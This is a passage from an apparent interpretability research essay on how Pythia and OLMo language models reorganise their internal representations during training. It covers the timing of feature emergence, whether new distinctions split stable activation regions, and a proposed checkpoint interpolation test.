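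Size had little effect on when Pythia models went through their main reorganisation. Ge et al. also found the same turning point in their smallest and largest models. All of these models share a training schedule, in which the learning rate stops rising when warmup ends at step 1,430, so the schedule could contribute to the common timing. He et al. tested this in models with 31 million parameters. Halving the warmup did not change when features of the unembedding matrix typically peaked, but raising the matrix's learning rate made them peak earlier. The order and timing of learning can therefore depend on the optimiser as well as on the strength of patterns in the data.

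Model size may have more effect on which features appear at all. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) reports that features in several domains emerge only past certain thresholds of both training time and model size. If larger models represent distinctions that smaller ones lack, they could also have more stable regions. Ge and colleagues' crosscoders can't settle this, because the one for Pythia-6.9B had only a third as many features as the one for Pythia-160M.

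### Whether new distinctions split stable regions

The OLMo-7B slices in which regions may be splitting begin at 50 billion tokens, long after the burst of new features in Pythia at about 2 billion. Any regions that split after that would have to reflect later and probably finer distinctions. OLMo-1B, from the same family, acquired features for such distinctions between 33 billion and 3 trillion tokens, including one for plural nouns that describe jobs or skills. Its accuracy on verb agreement had mostly levelled off by then. This is the best match in timing between new features and possible splits, although the two observations come from models of different sizes.

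Category clusters in OLMo-2-1B loosen after about 1 billion tokens. This is also consistent with the model learning to tell contexts apart, which would spread them out. But contexts can spread out without a boundary forming between them.

A new feature and a new boundary can each appear without the other. If later layers respond to a new feature in proportion to its strength, the output will change smoothly, without forming a boundary. If they begin to apply a threshold to an old feature, a region can split even though the crosscoder finds no new feature at the layer it examines. The crosscoder studies measure or estimate the effect of removing whole features, which doesn't show where along a path the output changes.

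The choice of which output to measure also affects when a region seems to split. He et al. trained linear classifiers to detect from the last layer's activation whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural. In Pythia-6.9B, the classifier was nearly perfect by step 512, while the model's own choice between "is" and "are" was still at chance. Janiak et al. measured distance before the unembedding, so their method could detect a separation between singular and plural subjects at step 512 that a measurement of the predicted verb would miss.

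A direct test would use early Pythia checkpoints and interpolate between the activations of two sentences that differ in a broad or narrow way. One pair might differ in whether the next word is a noun or a verb, another in whether the verb is singular or plural, and a third in which of two similar verbs fits best. The distance between activations at the patched layer should be the same for every pair. If regions split from coarse to fine, two plateaus should appear earliest in training for the noun–verb pair and latest for the pair with similar verbs. The test would also have to measure the strength of each distinction in the training text, since Saxe and colleagues' theory predicts that a network can learn a common narrow distinction before a rare broad one.
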